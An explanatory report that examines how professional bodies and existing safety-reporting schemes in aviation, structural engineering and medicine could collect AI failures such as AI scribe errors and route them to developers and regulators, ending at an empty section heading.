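# Professional associations as channels for reporting AI failures

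## What would it mean for a profession to report AI failures?

Doctors, lawyers and engineers now use artificial intelligence (AI) for part of their work. A family doctor may use an AI scribe, software that listens to a consultation and drafts the clinical note. A lawyer may ask a language model for earlier court decisions on a point, and an engineer may have one summarise a building code. They remain responsible for the result, so they have reason to check the software's output, and they sometimes find errors. If a doctor only corrects the note, the company that built the scribe may never hear about the error.

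Reporting such errors as a profession would mean that many practitioners send what they see to one place, where someone compares the reports and passes the findings to people able to change the software or restrict its use. Aviation and medicine have long had schemes of this kind. For AI, one possible recipient is a professional body, meaning any organisation that represents, trains, examines or regulates the members of a profession. It would act as an intermediary between the professionals and the system's developer and deployer. The developer is the company that builds the AI model or the product based on it (called the "provider" in EU law), and the deployer is the organisation that uses the system, such as a hospital, a law firm or an engineering practice.

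### Professional bodies and their powers

British family medicine has several professional bodies, with very different powers over doctors. *GP training and registration*, a guide from the Royal College of General Practitioners (RCGP), describes their roles. The British Medical Association (BMA) is a trade union and professional body that negotiates pay and contracts and campaigns for doctors. As a membership association, it acts for its members and has no legal power to discipline the profession. The RCGP is a medical college concerned with the training curriculum, examinations and continuing education. The General Medical Council (GMC), the professional regulator, registers and licenses doctors, investigates concerns about them and acts against those who fall short. If the BMA or the RCGP asked for reports of AI errors, doctors could ignore the request and keep their licences.

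The GMC's standards, as explained in its *Artificial intelligence and innovative technologies*, say that doctors must report adverse incidents with medical devices, including software that uses AI, if those incidents put someone at risk "or have the potential to do so". According to Londonwide LMCs' *Good medical practice 2024 summary*, "must" marks a legal or ethical duty that a doctor has to meet or justify not meeting. The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), not the GMC, approves and regulates the devices, so the GMC can require a doctor to report a fault that it has no power to correct. The GMC's *Leadership and management* advice directs doctors to their workplace's reporting procedure.

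In the United States, an outsider can learn little about the powers of a lawyers' organisation from its name. *The End of Mandatory State Bars* (Levin, 2020) notes that the most common form of state bar is the mandatory bar, which lawyers have to join and pay for as a condition of their licence. Many mandatory bars also regulate lawyers by handling admission, licensing and discipline, which voluntary bars do not do, according to 2Civility's *SCOTUS Denies Petitions Challenging Mandatory Bar Associations*. North Carolina separates regulation from other bar work. According to research from Washington Courts, its State Bar, which the legislature created, disciplines lawyers and adopts their code of ethics, while a separate voluntary Bar Association runs specialist sections and training. Of the two, only the State Bar could require lawyers to report AI failures.

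Engineering institutions in the UK have less control over engineers. Engineering Council's *Recognition in the UK* describes a profession that regulates itself through protected titles such as Chartered Engineer. Engineers who want a title must join a licensed institution and register, but registration is optional. The Engineering Council explains that anyone may generally practise as an engineer, except in some mostly safety-related work that law or industry standards reserve for approved people. Engineering Council's *Our professional titles* says that registered engineers must work within professional codes. An institution's code could require them to report AI errors, but the duty would bind only engineers who had chosen to register. Those who broke it would risk losing their title, but seldom their livelihood.

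Only regulators can require reports, but they can also punish the people who submit them. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, compared reporting systems in nine safety-critical industries and found few that try both to learn from errors and to hold people responsible for them, because the two aims tend to call for opposite designs. Members of a professional association have less to fear from reporting to it, but they are not obliged to do so.

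### Failures, incidents and near misses

Suppose a family doctor tells a patient with a persistent itch that she will prescribe hydroxyzine, an antihistamine. Her AI scribe writes hydralazine, a drug that lowers blood pressure. The doctor reads the draft and corrects the name before signing. This case is invented, but the MHRA has warned family doctors about AI tools that make things up when they transcribe or summarise appointments, according to Pulse's *MHRA asks GPs to report all AI inaccuracies to Yellow Card scheme*.

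The scribe's error was an AI failure, which is an output or action of an AI system that is wrong or unsafe for the task, whether or not it harms anyone. It was also a near miss, a failure that could have caused harm but that someone caught, or that happened to do none. If the doctor had signed the note and the patient had fainted after taking the tablets, it would have been an incident, an event in which an AI failure contributed to harm. The software behaves the same way in both cases and would need the same repair.

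Wei and Heim trace the steps further back. They call a flaw in the system a hazard, which becomes a situation once the system comes into contact with the outside world and can then lead to a near miss or a harm event. The scribe's tendency to confuse two drug names would exist before any patient walked in, and would start to matter in a clinic that prescribes one of the drugs.

Most official definitions of an AI incident require actual harm. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly rich countries, has published definitions meant to work across jurisdictions. *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024) limits "AI incident" to events that lead to injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of rights, or damage to property, communities or the environment. Events that could plausibly have led to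 such harm, including near misses, are "AI hazards". The corrected prescription would therefore be a hazard, in the same category as a flaw that has not yet produced a wrong word.

The EU's AI Act is narrower still. Under the European Commission's *Article 3* text, an event is a "serious incident" only if it leads directly or indirectly to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The 2026 amendments left this definition unchanged, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 3* shows. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) confirms that the Act contains no duty to report plain "incidents". The draft defines malfunction to include any function that does not perform as intended, such as misclassification,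 so the scribe's error would probably qualify as one. It would still not be reportable, because it had none of the listed consequences. The European Commission does count harm that occurs through a professional's actions, for instance when a system wrongly rates a patient as low risk and the doctor then misses a condition. If the doctor spots the wrong rating in time, the event is not reportable. The same is true if a lawyer deletes a citation to a nonexistent court decision before filing.

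*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) found that most policy-oriented definitions rest on realised harm, though the public AI Incident Database also accepts "near harm" events. British rules on medical devices go further by placing a legal duty to report on manufacturers. The MHRA's examples for *The Medical Devices (Post-market Surveillance Requirements) (Amendment) (Great Britain) Regulations 2024* include a glucose monitor that fails to sound an alarm, whose user feels unwell and treats herself in time. The manufacturer has to report it because only the user's action prevented serious harm. Another example is an AI tool that helps to identify normal X-rays and misses an abnormality. These rules come close to covering the failures a professional sees, but a manufacturer can report only the failures it knows about, and the doctor who corrected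 the note may be the only person who knows about the error.

We can estimate only roughly, from hospital data, how much a harm-based definition leaves out. Wei and Heim cite one study in which 82% of reported safety incidents caused no harm, 18% caused minor or temporary harm and fewer than 1% caused major harm. They also quote an estimate that near misses are up to 300 times as common as harmful events. Neither figure concerns AI, and the first covers only events that staff chose to report. If AI errors in professional work follow a roughly similar pattern, a scheme limited to harmful events will collect a small and unrepresentative share of them. Sidhu and colleagues note that mature high-risk industries monitor near misses systematically and that AI has no widely adopted equivalent.

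### From the error to the correction

A correction reaches every user of the scribe only if seven conditions are met: a failure occurs, someone notices it, that person decides to report it, the law allows the disclosure, a body receives and checks the report, that body combines it with other reports, and a developer or regulator acts.

Evidence of the failure can disappear quickly. Once the doctor has corrected the wrong name, the signed note shows only the right one. If the software keeps neither the draft nor the audio, nobody can later establish whether the scribe misheard the word or heard it correctly and wrote another, and the developer has no example to test a fix on. Sidhu and colleagues point out that deployers may be unable to monitor some of the context in which a system worked, including material users gave it.

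A tired doctor might sign the software's mistaken prescription for hydralazine without reading it. The drug is then recorded as her own decision, and the patient may take it. A pharmacist who queries the prescription will think the doctor made the mistake, because nothing shows that it came from software. Missing the error therefore puts the patient at risk, and it may also keep people from recognizing the software's failure, even if they discover the error later.

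If a clinician notices an AI error and tells no one, her patient is safe, but a colleague in the next town gets no warning about the same error. Near misses are especially easy to leave unreported because the problem looks solved to the person who caught it.

Confidentiality can stop the doctor from sending a report she wants to send. If she does send one but is unsure about the law, she may cut the two drug names along with the patient's, which would ruin the report. The developer needs the drug names, the software version and the wording of the draft, but not the patient's identity.

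The report then has to reach someone who can act on it. Wei and Heim cite a European Commission poll in which people took problems with faulty consumer products to the retailer or service provider 81% of the time, to the manufacturer 26% of the time and to a government agency 10% of the time. Doctors too may well turn to whoever is nearest, perhaps a practice manager or an IT supplier, and the report may go no further. A body that does receive the report must also check it, or it would blame the software for errors that arose because the doctor misspoke or the microphone failed.

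One report of this mix-up looks like a chance mishearing, but thirty reports from unconnected practices, all involving the same two drugs, form a signal, which is a pattern strong enough to justify an investigation but not to prove a cause. Nobody will see the pattern if the reports are in thirty separate files or on forms that can't be compared. Dixon and Frase (2024), in *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, found this problem in American hospital reporting, where many states started from one national list of serious events and then altered it, making national figures hard to assemble. Sidhu and colleagues list it as an open problem whether repeats of one failure should count as one incident or many, but a body looking for patterns needs above all to keep the repeats.

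The last step is escalation, in which the receiving body passes a report or a signal to someone with power over the software. The developer might add a check for drug names that sound alike, or a regulator might require a warning. Without this step, the reports are only stored, and the doctors who wrote them have little reason to write more. Wei and Heim treat reporting as the start of a longer process of investigation, analysis and intervention, which they judge is not yet mature for AI.

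Losses at each step of reporting multiply. Suppose doctors noticed half of all such errors, decided to report half of those, felt free to disclose half of what they had decided to report, and got half of these reports to a body that could use them. About six errors in a hundred would reach that body. The fractions are invented, but any reporting scheme can lose nearly all errors this way, even if no single step fails completely.

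### What a professional can see

A developer with full access to the scribe's records might still miss the error. Hydralazine is a real drug, spelled correctly in a fluent sentence, so an automatic check of the text alone would be unlikely to flag it. The doctor knows what she said and that the patient came about an itch. Professionals also see what happens afterwards, such as when the patient comes back dizzy, the judge cannot find the cited decision, or the contractor calls to say that the steel does not fit. The developer may have no record of any of these events.

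Sidhu and colleagues argue that no single party can see every sign of harm, and that developers and deployers may miss some incidents unless the people affected report them. They cite an analysis of generative AI cloud services in which humans, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. Those incidents were faults in running services, which operators could build monitors to detect. A wrong drug name in a well-formed note should be harder for a machine to detect, so humans may report a larger share of such errors, but the study did not measure that.

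Professionals also have blind spots. The doctor sees only her own patients, so she cannot tell whether the scribe confuses the two names once in a hundred consultations or once in a million. Calculating that rate requires knowing how many times people used the system, and the developer or deployer is more likely to have that number. Other witnesses are useful too. In an emergency department study that Wei and Heim describe, reports from healthcare staff most often brought new incidents to light, but patients, their families and the hospital's risk managers also found some.

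### An existing proposal

Policy researchers have already proposed that professional bodies could receive reports of AI failures. In a paper for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, Dixon and Frase propose a hybrid framework that combines mandatory, voluntary and citizen reporting. Under mandatory reporting, regulations require organisations to report certain incidents, usually to a government agency. Voluntary reporting encourages individuals and groups to report, and gives them guidelines for doing so, usually to a government agency or a professional group. Citizen reporting is open to the public, journalists and watchdog organisations. All three kinds of report should go to an independent organisation outside the company concerned, such as a government agency, a professional association or an oversight body. A central authority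 would set minimum requirements for agencies and non-governmental organisations to adapt.

They combine the three because each misses something. To argue against relying on voluntary reporting, they cite figures from New York, where a mandatory state system recorded 11,028 adverse events between 1998 and 2003, while a national voluntary system received 176 reports from the state over a similar period. But the two systems count different events. The voluntary system, run by the hospital accreditor The Joint Commission, collects only events that end in death, permanent harm or severe temporary harm, so the figures don't show how large the gap would be if both systems counted the same events.

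Dixon and Frase also acknowledge a different weakness in mandatory rules, which leave incidents outside the scope of the regulations unrecorded. A mandate that depends on harm would not cover the corrected prescription. Citizen reporting would be unlikely to catch it either, since the two main public databases of AI incidents rely largely on media reports, and a mistake that a doctor fixes before signing does not make the news. That leaves voluntary reporting. The GMC's rule does not fit neatly into any of the three categories, because it puts a duty on the individual doctor, while CSET's mandatory category puts one on organisations. Dixon and Frase name the professional association only as an example, and do not work out which kind of body they mean, how it would check a report or who would pay for the work.

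## How do the reporting schemes that professions already run work?

Dixon and Frase did not settle how a professional association would check a report of an AI failure or who would pay for the work. The people who run reporting schemes in aviation, construction and medicine had to settle both questions. Those schemes were not designed for AI, but they too rely on professionals to report mistakes they have already caught.

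### The Aviation Safety Reporting System

On 1 December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Dulles Airport in Virginia flew into a mountaintop, killing everyone on board. The crew had misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control and descended too soon. Investigators learned that six weeks earlier a crew from another airline had misunderstood the same clearance at the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. According to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026), that airline warned its own pilots, but no system existed for warning pilots at other airlines.

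The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, set up a voluntary reporting programme in 1975. Because the FAA also punishes pilots who break its rules, it soon decided that more reports would come in if they went to someone else. NASA, which has no power over pilots, designed the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) and has run it since April 1976, with funding from the FAA. NASA's 2025 *Supporting Statement* puts the cost of processing the reports at about $3 million a year. At the volume NASA expected, that is roughly $24 a report.

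Anyone may report, including pilots, air traffic controllers, flight attendants and mechanics. In the FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021), the regulator promises not to seek the reports from NASA or use them in enforcement, except where they concern crimes or accidents. It also offers reporters limited immunity. If the FAA learns from another source that a pilot broke a rule, it may still find a violation, but it will not fine her or suspend her certificate if she meets certain conditions. The violation must have been inadvertent. It must not have involved a crime or an accident, or revealed a lack of competence, and the FAA must not have found her in violation during the previous five years. She must also prove that she sent NASA a report within ten days of the violation, or of the date when she knew or should have known about it. (Air traffic controllers come under a separate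 programme.)

A person who reports to NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) can prove she filed with a strip from the top of the report form, which carries her name and contact details. NASA date-stamps the strip, returns it and keeps no copy. The report is therefore confidential when it arrives and becomes anonymous once the strip is returned. Until then, an analyst can telephone her to ask what she meant. Afterwards, NASA could not reveal her name even if someone demanded it. The FAA states that NASA has never breached a reporter's confidentiality.

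Reports about accidents and crimes get none of this protection, and NASA passes them to the authorities with the names still attached. ASRS therefore mainly collects near misses and lesser events, almost the opposite of what the EU's AI Act covers.

According to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*, which has data up to December 2023, two analysts screen each report within five working days. The scheme's analysts are experienced pilots, controllers and mechanics, who can tell a dangerous event from one that is only unusual. If several people have reported the same event, the analysts combine their accounts into one record. They keep separate records for different events of the same kind, which is one workable answer to the question Sidhu and colleagues raised about counting repeated AI failures. The analysts put every report into a broad category, then choose some for detailed coding and publication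 in a searchable database. They remove identifying details, and NASA destroys the original reports.

ASRS received about 400 reports a month in its early days. In June 2026 it received 11,992, according to NASA's *General Aviation in Complex Airspace* (2026). Most reports now come through airlines, which forward them electronically from their own reporting systems. In its 2025 estimate, NASA expected about 107,100 of 126,000 yearly reports to arrive this way. A hospital or law firm could forward reports of AI failures in the same way, so its staff would have only one form to fill in. This works only if the employer already collects such reports and is willing to share them.

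NASA does not verify reports itself. If a report describes a hazard, NASA sends an alert, without identifying details, to an organisation that can investigate. One alert in 2023 concerned two charts that showed different directions for aircraft to circle while waiting near a navigation beacon. The FAA confirmed the discrepancy and said that it should have the charts corrected by October. Another alert that year concerned confusing taxi instructions at Charlotte airport in North Carolina. The reply was that a ramp controller had misspoken, so the procedure needed no change. NASA also credits ASRS with considerable input into the "sterile cockpit" rule of 1981, which limits crews to essential duties during critical phases of flight.

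ASRS cannot order anyone to fix anything, and some hazards persist for years. In the August 2026 newsletter, a controller described two aircraft on a collision course near Teterboro Airport in New Jersey, begged for a change to the approach, and wrote that "Controllers have been screaming about this for years". Pierobon (2026), in *Trusting the Process*, argues that voluntary reporting depends on people believing that their reports will get a meaningful response, and a reporter at Teterboro would have reason to doubt that theirs will.

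A membership association could copy much of this for AI, including the returned strip and the expert analysts, but not the immunity, because it has no penalties to waive. A doctor who signed a wrong AI-drafted prescription and then reported it would need the General Medical Council to promise immunity, and an American lawyer would need the same promise from the body that disciplines lawyers in her state.

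### CROSS

The Institution of Structural Engineers (IStructE) and the Institution of Civil Engineers (ICE) founded Britain's Standing Committee on Structural Safety in 1976. The committee learned about failures from technical journals and court cases, but according to Soane (2020), in *CROSS*, its members realised that many events never reached them. In 2005 it set up a confidential reporting scheme, CROSS (now short for Collaborative Reporting for Safer Structures), to collect what engineers had seen but not published. Its founder, Alastair Soane, modelled it on ASRS, according to Gibbins (2021), in *Sharing structural and fire safety intelligence*. The two institutions each own half of the company that runs it, according to ICE's *Help CROSS to create a safer built environment*.

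People can report a concern to CROSS about any structure at any stage, from design to demolition. Designated staff receive the report and, according to an interview in IFSEC Global, only they know who sent it or which building it concerns. They remove those details before passing the report to a panel of experts, who add comments. Lawyers review the text and the reporter reads it before CROSS publishes it. The reporter's review is useful because only she can tell whether the editing has distorted what happened or left in a detail that her colleagues would recognise.

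*The Formation, Development, and Future of CROSS* (2022) notes that the experts are volunteers, which keeps the scheme affordable but limits how many reports it can handle. They also work from an account with the building's name removed, so they can judge whether the account makes engineering sense but cannot inspect the building.

*What we're learning from CROSS* (Livesey, 2025) describes the format of the scheme's published reports. Each report opens with a sentence or two that lets a busy reader decide whether it is relevant. It then gives lessons for each kind of reader, such as engineers, clients or contractors, followed by the edited account and the panel's view of what went wrong and how to avoid it. CROSS also sends out quarterly newsletters, according to IStructE's *CROSS*, and issues safety alerts on significant concerns.

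Livesey (2023), in *Safety reports stress need for cultural change*, reported that CROSS had published more than 1,000 reports in its first twenty years. ASRS now receives about that many every three days. Livesey counted just over 100 new CROSS reports in the nearly two years after a relaunch in March 2021, and noted that few people in the industry subscribed to the newsletter. A scheme this small can still explain single failures well and identify problems that recur across reports. CROSS issued an alert about balconies in February 2022 after a run of reports about them.

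The relaunch followed the Grenfell Tower fire, which killed 72 people in London in 2017. Judith Hackitt, who led the government's review of building regulations, recommended strengthening CROSS and extending it beyond structural safety. The government paid for the expansion into fire safety, and the Institution of Fire Engineers joined as a supporter. The Building Safety Act 2022 then required the new Building Safety Regulator to appoint an independent operator for a voluntary reporting system. CROSS ran this system on an interim basis from April 2023 and won a competitive tender to continue until at least 2028, according to IStructE's *CROSS-UK named as the official Voluntary Occurrence Reporting System for building safety* (2025). A separate scheme requires those responsible for higher-risk buildings to report certain dangers to the regulator.

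The Building Safety Regulator promises in *How voluntary occurrence reporting helps us learn and improve* that no enforcement action will result from a voluntary report. This promise covers only action that results from the report, so it is narrower than the FAA's offer to waive a penalty when the FAA discovers the violation some other way.

The scheme has also spread to Australia, where CROSS-AUS started in 2018, and to the United States, where the structural institute of the American Society of Civil Engineers formed CROSS-US in 2019, according to Designing Buildings' *Collaborative Reporting for Safer Structures UK*.

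The case of reinforced autoclaved aerated concrete (RAAC), a lightweight material found in the roofs of many British schools, most clearly shows what a CROSS warning can do and how slowly it can work. After a roof fell in at a primary school in Kent, the Standing Committee issued an alert in May 2019. It recommended replacing all RAAC planks installed before 1980, according to Schools Week's *The ticking time bomb leaving schools liable to collapse*. CROSS's *Confidential Reporting on Structural Safety newsletter 58* describes how the alert prompted an engineer to report another school roof, which had collapsed over an empty classroom two years earlier, in 2017.

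The education department did not tell schools to close every space with RAAC in it until 2023. EPI's *RAAC in schools* traces the first safety concerns to the mid-1990s, so the closures cannot be credited to the 2019 alert alone. Owners who read the alert that year had to find the planks and pay for new roofs themselves. A developer can correct an AI model for all its users at once, so a good warning about AI should be quicker to act on. That warning would have to reach the developer, though, and CROSS writes mainly for other engineers.

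### RO-ILS

American radiation oncologists, who treat cancer with radiation, have had their own scheme since 2014, the Radiation Oncology Incident Learning System (RO-ILS). Their specialty society founded it with the American Association of Physicists in Medicine. Individuals can report to it only after their clinic has signed a contract with the patient safety organisation that holds the data. A 2005 federal law protects reports made to such organisations.

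Staff record errors and near misses in their clinic's own part of the system, and the clinic decides which ones to send to the national database. By February 2015, eight months after the launch, 27 sites had recorded 739 events and sent on 358 of them. Only the clinics that recorded the rest could learn from them. If law firms had the same choice over AI errors, they might well withhold the most embarrassing ones.

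Specialists in the field review the national reports and publish summaries and case studies that do not name the clinic. One recurring problem has been wrong instructions for moving a patient into position under the beam. The scheme mainly produces advice on preventing such errors, and each clinic decides whether to change its own checks, so the scheme's effects are harder to trace than a correction to a chart. This model is attractive for AI because the people who read the reports are experts. Radiotherapy relies heavily on planning software, and a medical physicist can often judge whether an error began with the software or with the person using it.

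### Asking instead of waiting

ASRS, CROSS and RO-ILS are passive schemes, which rely on people to submit reports unprompted. The British Paediatric Surveillance Unit, founded in 1986, is an active one. It originally sent consultant paediatricians in the UK and Ireland an orange card every month with a short list of rare conditions. Consultants wrote down how many cases of each they had seen, or ticked a box if they had none. Email later replaced the card. For most of the unit's first three decades, about nine in ten consultants replied in a typical month.

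The card did not identify the child. Researchers studying the condition sent a questionnaire to the doctor who had reported a case, removed duplicates where two doctors had seen the same patient, and published the results. Because the conditions are rare, a study might collect a few dozen or a few hundred cases. The unit's surveillance of HIV in children contributed to the evidence behind the 1999 policy of offering an HIV test to every pregnant woman in England. Doctors had little to fear from taking part because they were reporting diseases rather than mistakes.

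The "nothing to report" box lets a scheme distinguish people who saw no cases from people who did not reply. In an invented example, 3,000 consultants receive a card and 2,700 reply. Of those, 18 report one case each and 2,682 say they saw none. If the 300 who did not reply saw cases at the same rate, there would be about two more. A passive scheme that receives 18 unprompted reports cannot make a similar estimate, because nobody knows how many people saw the same thing and did not report it. For this reason, Soane warns that CROSS's statistics do not necessarily represent the industry.

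A professional body could ask a sample of family doctors each month whether their AI scribe had put a wrong drug name in a draft. The answers would show how many doctors were seeing the problem, but not how often it occurred per consultation. They would also be less reliable than the paediatricians' answers, because a consultant remembers a child with a rare disease, while a doctor who corrects several drafts a day will forget most of them and cannot report the errors she missed. There is also little reason to expect nine in ten busy family doctors to reply, as members of a small specialty did.

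Active schemes are also limited to conditions that someone has put on the card. Nobody would have listed the confusion of hydroxyzine with hydralazine before a doctor noticed it. Passive reports are better at finding failures that nobody expected, and a card could then measure how widespread a particular one was.

### What engineering bodies have done about AI

Engineers already use AI to find design codes, help build computer models of structures and draft reports, according to IStructE's *Implementing AI in structural engineering*. IStructE's *Calculation models*, which covers the use of language models in calculations, tells engineers to treat a language model as an inexperienced junior colleague who is overconfident and unlikely to ask for help. They should give it the context of the project, break the task into small steps and specify the form of the answer, with clause and equation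 numbers. The model may explain a method, but a person should do the calculation. The engineer should check the answer against the design code, because models sometimes invent equations.

The advice against letting models calculate is dated, because it draws on an answer that GPT-4 gave in June 2025 and current models are far better at mathematics. The rules on checking are less dated. IStructE does not accept a language model as an independent checker, and holds the person who used the model responsible for the work. For the more demanding checks on roads and bridges, which require independence between designer and checker, it wants the designer to record which model was used. The checker must then avoid that model and any tool built on it, even one sold under another name, because both could miss the same errors.

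This reasoning applies to reporting too. If two engineering firms use differently branded tools that run on the same model, their errors may have a common cause, which wouldn't show in a scheme that recorded only the brand. Engineers who follow IStructE's guidance already keep the record that would reveal the connection, but the guidance doesn't tell an engineer who finds an invented equation to report it to anyone.

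Other bodies in construction have taken up AI more recently. The Chartered Institution of Building Services Engineers (CIBSE), whose members design systems such as heating and ventilation, published a position statement in November 2026. Traviss (2026), in *CIBSE publishes position statement on responsible AI in building engineering*, describes it as covering AI's opportunities, risks and safeguards for the sector. The statement was the first task of a working group that includes engineers, architects and an AI lawyer. CIBSE Journal's *CIBSE assembles AI working group to shape future of building services* lists the group's topics, which include terminology, law, ethics and guidelines, but not collecting failure reports. The surveyors' professional body, RICS, has gone further in one respect, because its AI standard has been binding on members and regulated firms since 9 March 2026 (Ward,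 2026).

CROSS appears to have published no report involving AI. ICE's *20 safety lessons from 20 years of CROSS-UK* (2026) devotes one of its five themes to computers, but both examples under that theme, from 2016 and 2017, concern conventional software. The lack of AI reports is weak evidence that AI errors are rare in engineering, because CROSS publishes only about fifty reports a year and an engineer checking someone else's drawings may not know that AI helped produce them.

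Its reports on computer models are the nearest precedent for reports on AI failures. In one that Livesey describes, a designer working on a house needed a concrete slab to carry walls that did not line up with those below. To save time, the designer modelled the masonry walls as slim concrete ones. The software treated them as stiff beams and so underestimated how much the slab would bend and how much steel it needed. Nobody did a basic hand calculation or had the model reviewed. The builders put in less than half the required reinforcement, the slab cracked, and it needed major strengthening. In another report, in Building Engineer's *Cross UK Report 1210 & 1228*, an unqualified designer produced more than 40 pages of computer output for retaining walls that could have overturned.

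In both cases the software may have worked as its makers intended, and the remedy was better checking. Other reports attribute the error to the software itself. In the 2016 case, a building control officer kept seeing the same calculation error in designs, and CROSS's reporter traced it to a flaw in the program. CROSS (2026) reported in April that an engineer had found wrong data for a steel section in an analysis program's database. Reports of AI failures would also need to separate errors in use from faults in the software, since an engineer who asked a vague question needs different help from one whose model produced a made-up clause.

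An error in a steel database is also easy for others to confirm, because they can look up the same section and find the same wrong number. But a language model may give one engineer a made-up equation and the next engineer the correct one. A useful report would therefore need to include the engineer's exact question, the model's answer and the model version.

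## Where do AI failures seen by doctors go today?

There is little evidence yet from British engineering of how well reporting schemes work for AI, but there is more from medicine. Health bodies in Britain and the United States have asked clinicians to report AI errors, and some have disclosed how many reports they received.

### The Yellow Card scheme

In the UK, patients and health professionals report suspected problems with medicines and medical devices through the MHRA's Yellow Card scheme. The scheme began with side effects of medicines and now has a separate service for software and AI. People reporting a problem do not have to prove that the product caused it (MHRA, 2026).

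According to Pulse, the scheme defines an adverse incident with software as any event that caused or almost caused an injury, or that affected the treatment or diagnosis someone could receive. In the summer of 2025, the MHRA also asked GPs to report suspected inaccuracies in AI tools. The doctor who changed hydralazine back to hydroxyzine would therefore have had an error to report, even though her patient never received the wrong drug.

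One GP, commenting on Pulse's article, found the MHRA's request odd because doctors correct slips in their own first drafts without telling a regulator. But a fault in an AI scribe can recur in every practice that uses it, which is a reason to report it. Still, the request set no threshold for what to report, so taken literally it covered every misheard word.

By early August 2025, the MHRA had searched the Yellow Card database and found no adverse incident reports about AI scribes. Doctors were seeing errors, though. *Ambient AI in primary care*, a survey from the same month, recruited 1,003 GPs through a website for doctors and found 141 who used a scribe. Of these users, 45 said that errors occurred often or always, including 20 who reported errors with significant to critical implications. The survey relied on doctors' own judgement, and those who chose to answer may not be typical. Still,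 each of those 20 doctors could have sent a Yellow Card. More than half of the users also rated the scribe's notes as better than standard ones, so doctors may like a scribe and still see it make mistakes.

The number of reports had barely risen by the following spring. HSJ (2026), a news service for health managers, obtained figures showing five Yellow Cards about scribes in the 12 months to the start of May 2026. The reports concerned incorrect information, errors in saving files, and patients' consent to the product's use.

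HSJ also searched the reporting site for the 23 scribe suppliers registered with NHS England and found only three. The MHRA said that people could use a separate form for the others, but a doctor would have had to know about it. After HSJ's enquiry, the regulator added the missing 20. In November, the MHRA's chief safety officer still described reporting rates for medical devices, including those with AI, as low. That month the agency also launched an essay competition, with a first prize of £500, for medical and pharmacy students to propose ways to improve the reporting of AI-related events.

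Some clinicians do not know that they can use the Yellow Card scheme to report AI failures. The National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare, which advises the MHRA, called for evidence between December 2025 and February 2026 and received 761 responses. Summarising them, the MHRA (2026) reported limited awareness among some health professionals that Yellow Card already covers medical devices, including those with AI, but did not say how many were unaware. One health professional asked for a central system modelled on Yellow Card to collect errors and hallucinations, although the MHRA had already been asking GPs to report these through Yellow Card.

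The Commission also asked whether current rules were sufficient for monitoring products already on sale, and between 61% and 68% of each main group of respondents said they were not. These people chose to take part, so the percentages do not represent all doctors or patients. Health professionals blamed workload for much of the underreporting, and several respondents wanted a national reporting system for AI incidents. Others asked for guidance on what to report and what to leave out, which would answer the GP's objection about first drafts. The MHRA published the Commission's final recommendations in September in *National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare* (2026).

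### When a scribe is not a medical device

In 2025 the MHRA advised GPs to use only scribes registered as medical devices. NHS England thought that products using generative AI to summarise consultations would probably count as medical devices. The MHRA's *Ambient voice technology-enabled products* (2026), published on 29 July, puts many of these products outside the device rules. Under this guidance, a scribe is not a medical device if its manufacturer intends it only to transcribe or summarise a consultation, draft letters, organise information for the record or suggest codes for conditions mentioned aloud, all for a clinician to review. A scribe is a device if it suggests diagnoses or treatments, or if it orders tests without a clinician's approval.

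Whether a program counts as a medical device depends on the purpose its manufacturer states in its instructions, labels and advertising, so two identical programs can be classified differently. In the MHRA's examples, an AI scribe that only summarises conversations is not a device, but the same scribe sold with the claim that it "guides diagnosis and treatment planning" is one. An unintended output does not by itself change the classification, so a scribe intended only to summarise can remain outside the device rules even if it invents a diagnosis.

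Suppose an AI scribe is sold in two versions, one as a diagnostic aid and one as a note-taker, and both write hydralazine instead of hydroxyzine. The diagnostic aid's manufacturer must monitor its product, investigate problems and report serious incidents, including some near misses, to the MHRA. NHS England's *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products* says that the organisation using a device should report concerns about it through Yellow Card. The GMC's reporting duty on doctors also applies. None of these device rules covers the note-taker, although its error would put the patient at the same risk.

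The doctor might still think of sending a Yellow Card, but the MHRA's guidance doesn't mention incident reporting, so GPs cannot tell from it whether the 2025 request still applies to most scribes. A doctor also may not know which kind of scribe she has, since that can depend on sales material she has never read.

She can still use the health service's reporting system. NHS England tells organisations to record safety concerns in their local incident systems, which feed a national database called Learn from Patient Safety Events. *Medical device regulation for ambient voice technology products* (2026), a letter NHS England sent jointly with the MHRA on the day of the guidance, told executives to assure themselves that incident reporting arrangements were "clear and understood". The letter was addressed to hospital trusts, regional offices and the boards that plan local services, but not to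 GP practices, although GPs were already using scribes widely.

Under this system, a report may never reach the company that can correct the software. NHS England requires suppliers on its register to explain how they handle reporting and performance monitoring, and it advises buyers to seek contract terms that let them address poor performance. If an AI scribe isn't regulated as a medical device, the supplier's obligation to act on an error may therefore depend largely on what each buyer negotiated.

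The MHRA's approach relies on doctors catching a scribe's errors. This is reasonable in that device rules add cost and delay, and a doctor should read a scribe's summary before it enters the record, as she would a dictated letter. Raj Ratwani, who studies human factors at the American hospital group MedStar Health, described simulations in which physicians answered patients' messages using AI drafts. When a draft contained an error, 75% of the physicians missed it, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Merging AI Risk Management Into Patient Safety Reporting* (2026). The result gives reason to doubt review as the main safeguard, although a doctor who has just held the conversation may do better with a consultation note.

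Doctors' organisations also dispute that summarising is merely administrative. In *RCP expresses concern over MHRA decision*, the Royal College of Physicians argues that summarising involves judging what is important enough to include, which can influence a clinician's decisions. It expects individual clinicians and hospitals to bear more of the responsibility when an AI scribe contributes to harm. In BMJ's *AI scribes*, doctors and patient advocates complain that the guidance relies on doctors to judge the accuracy of products they are not trained to assess.

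### Errors that patients find

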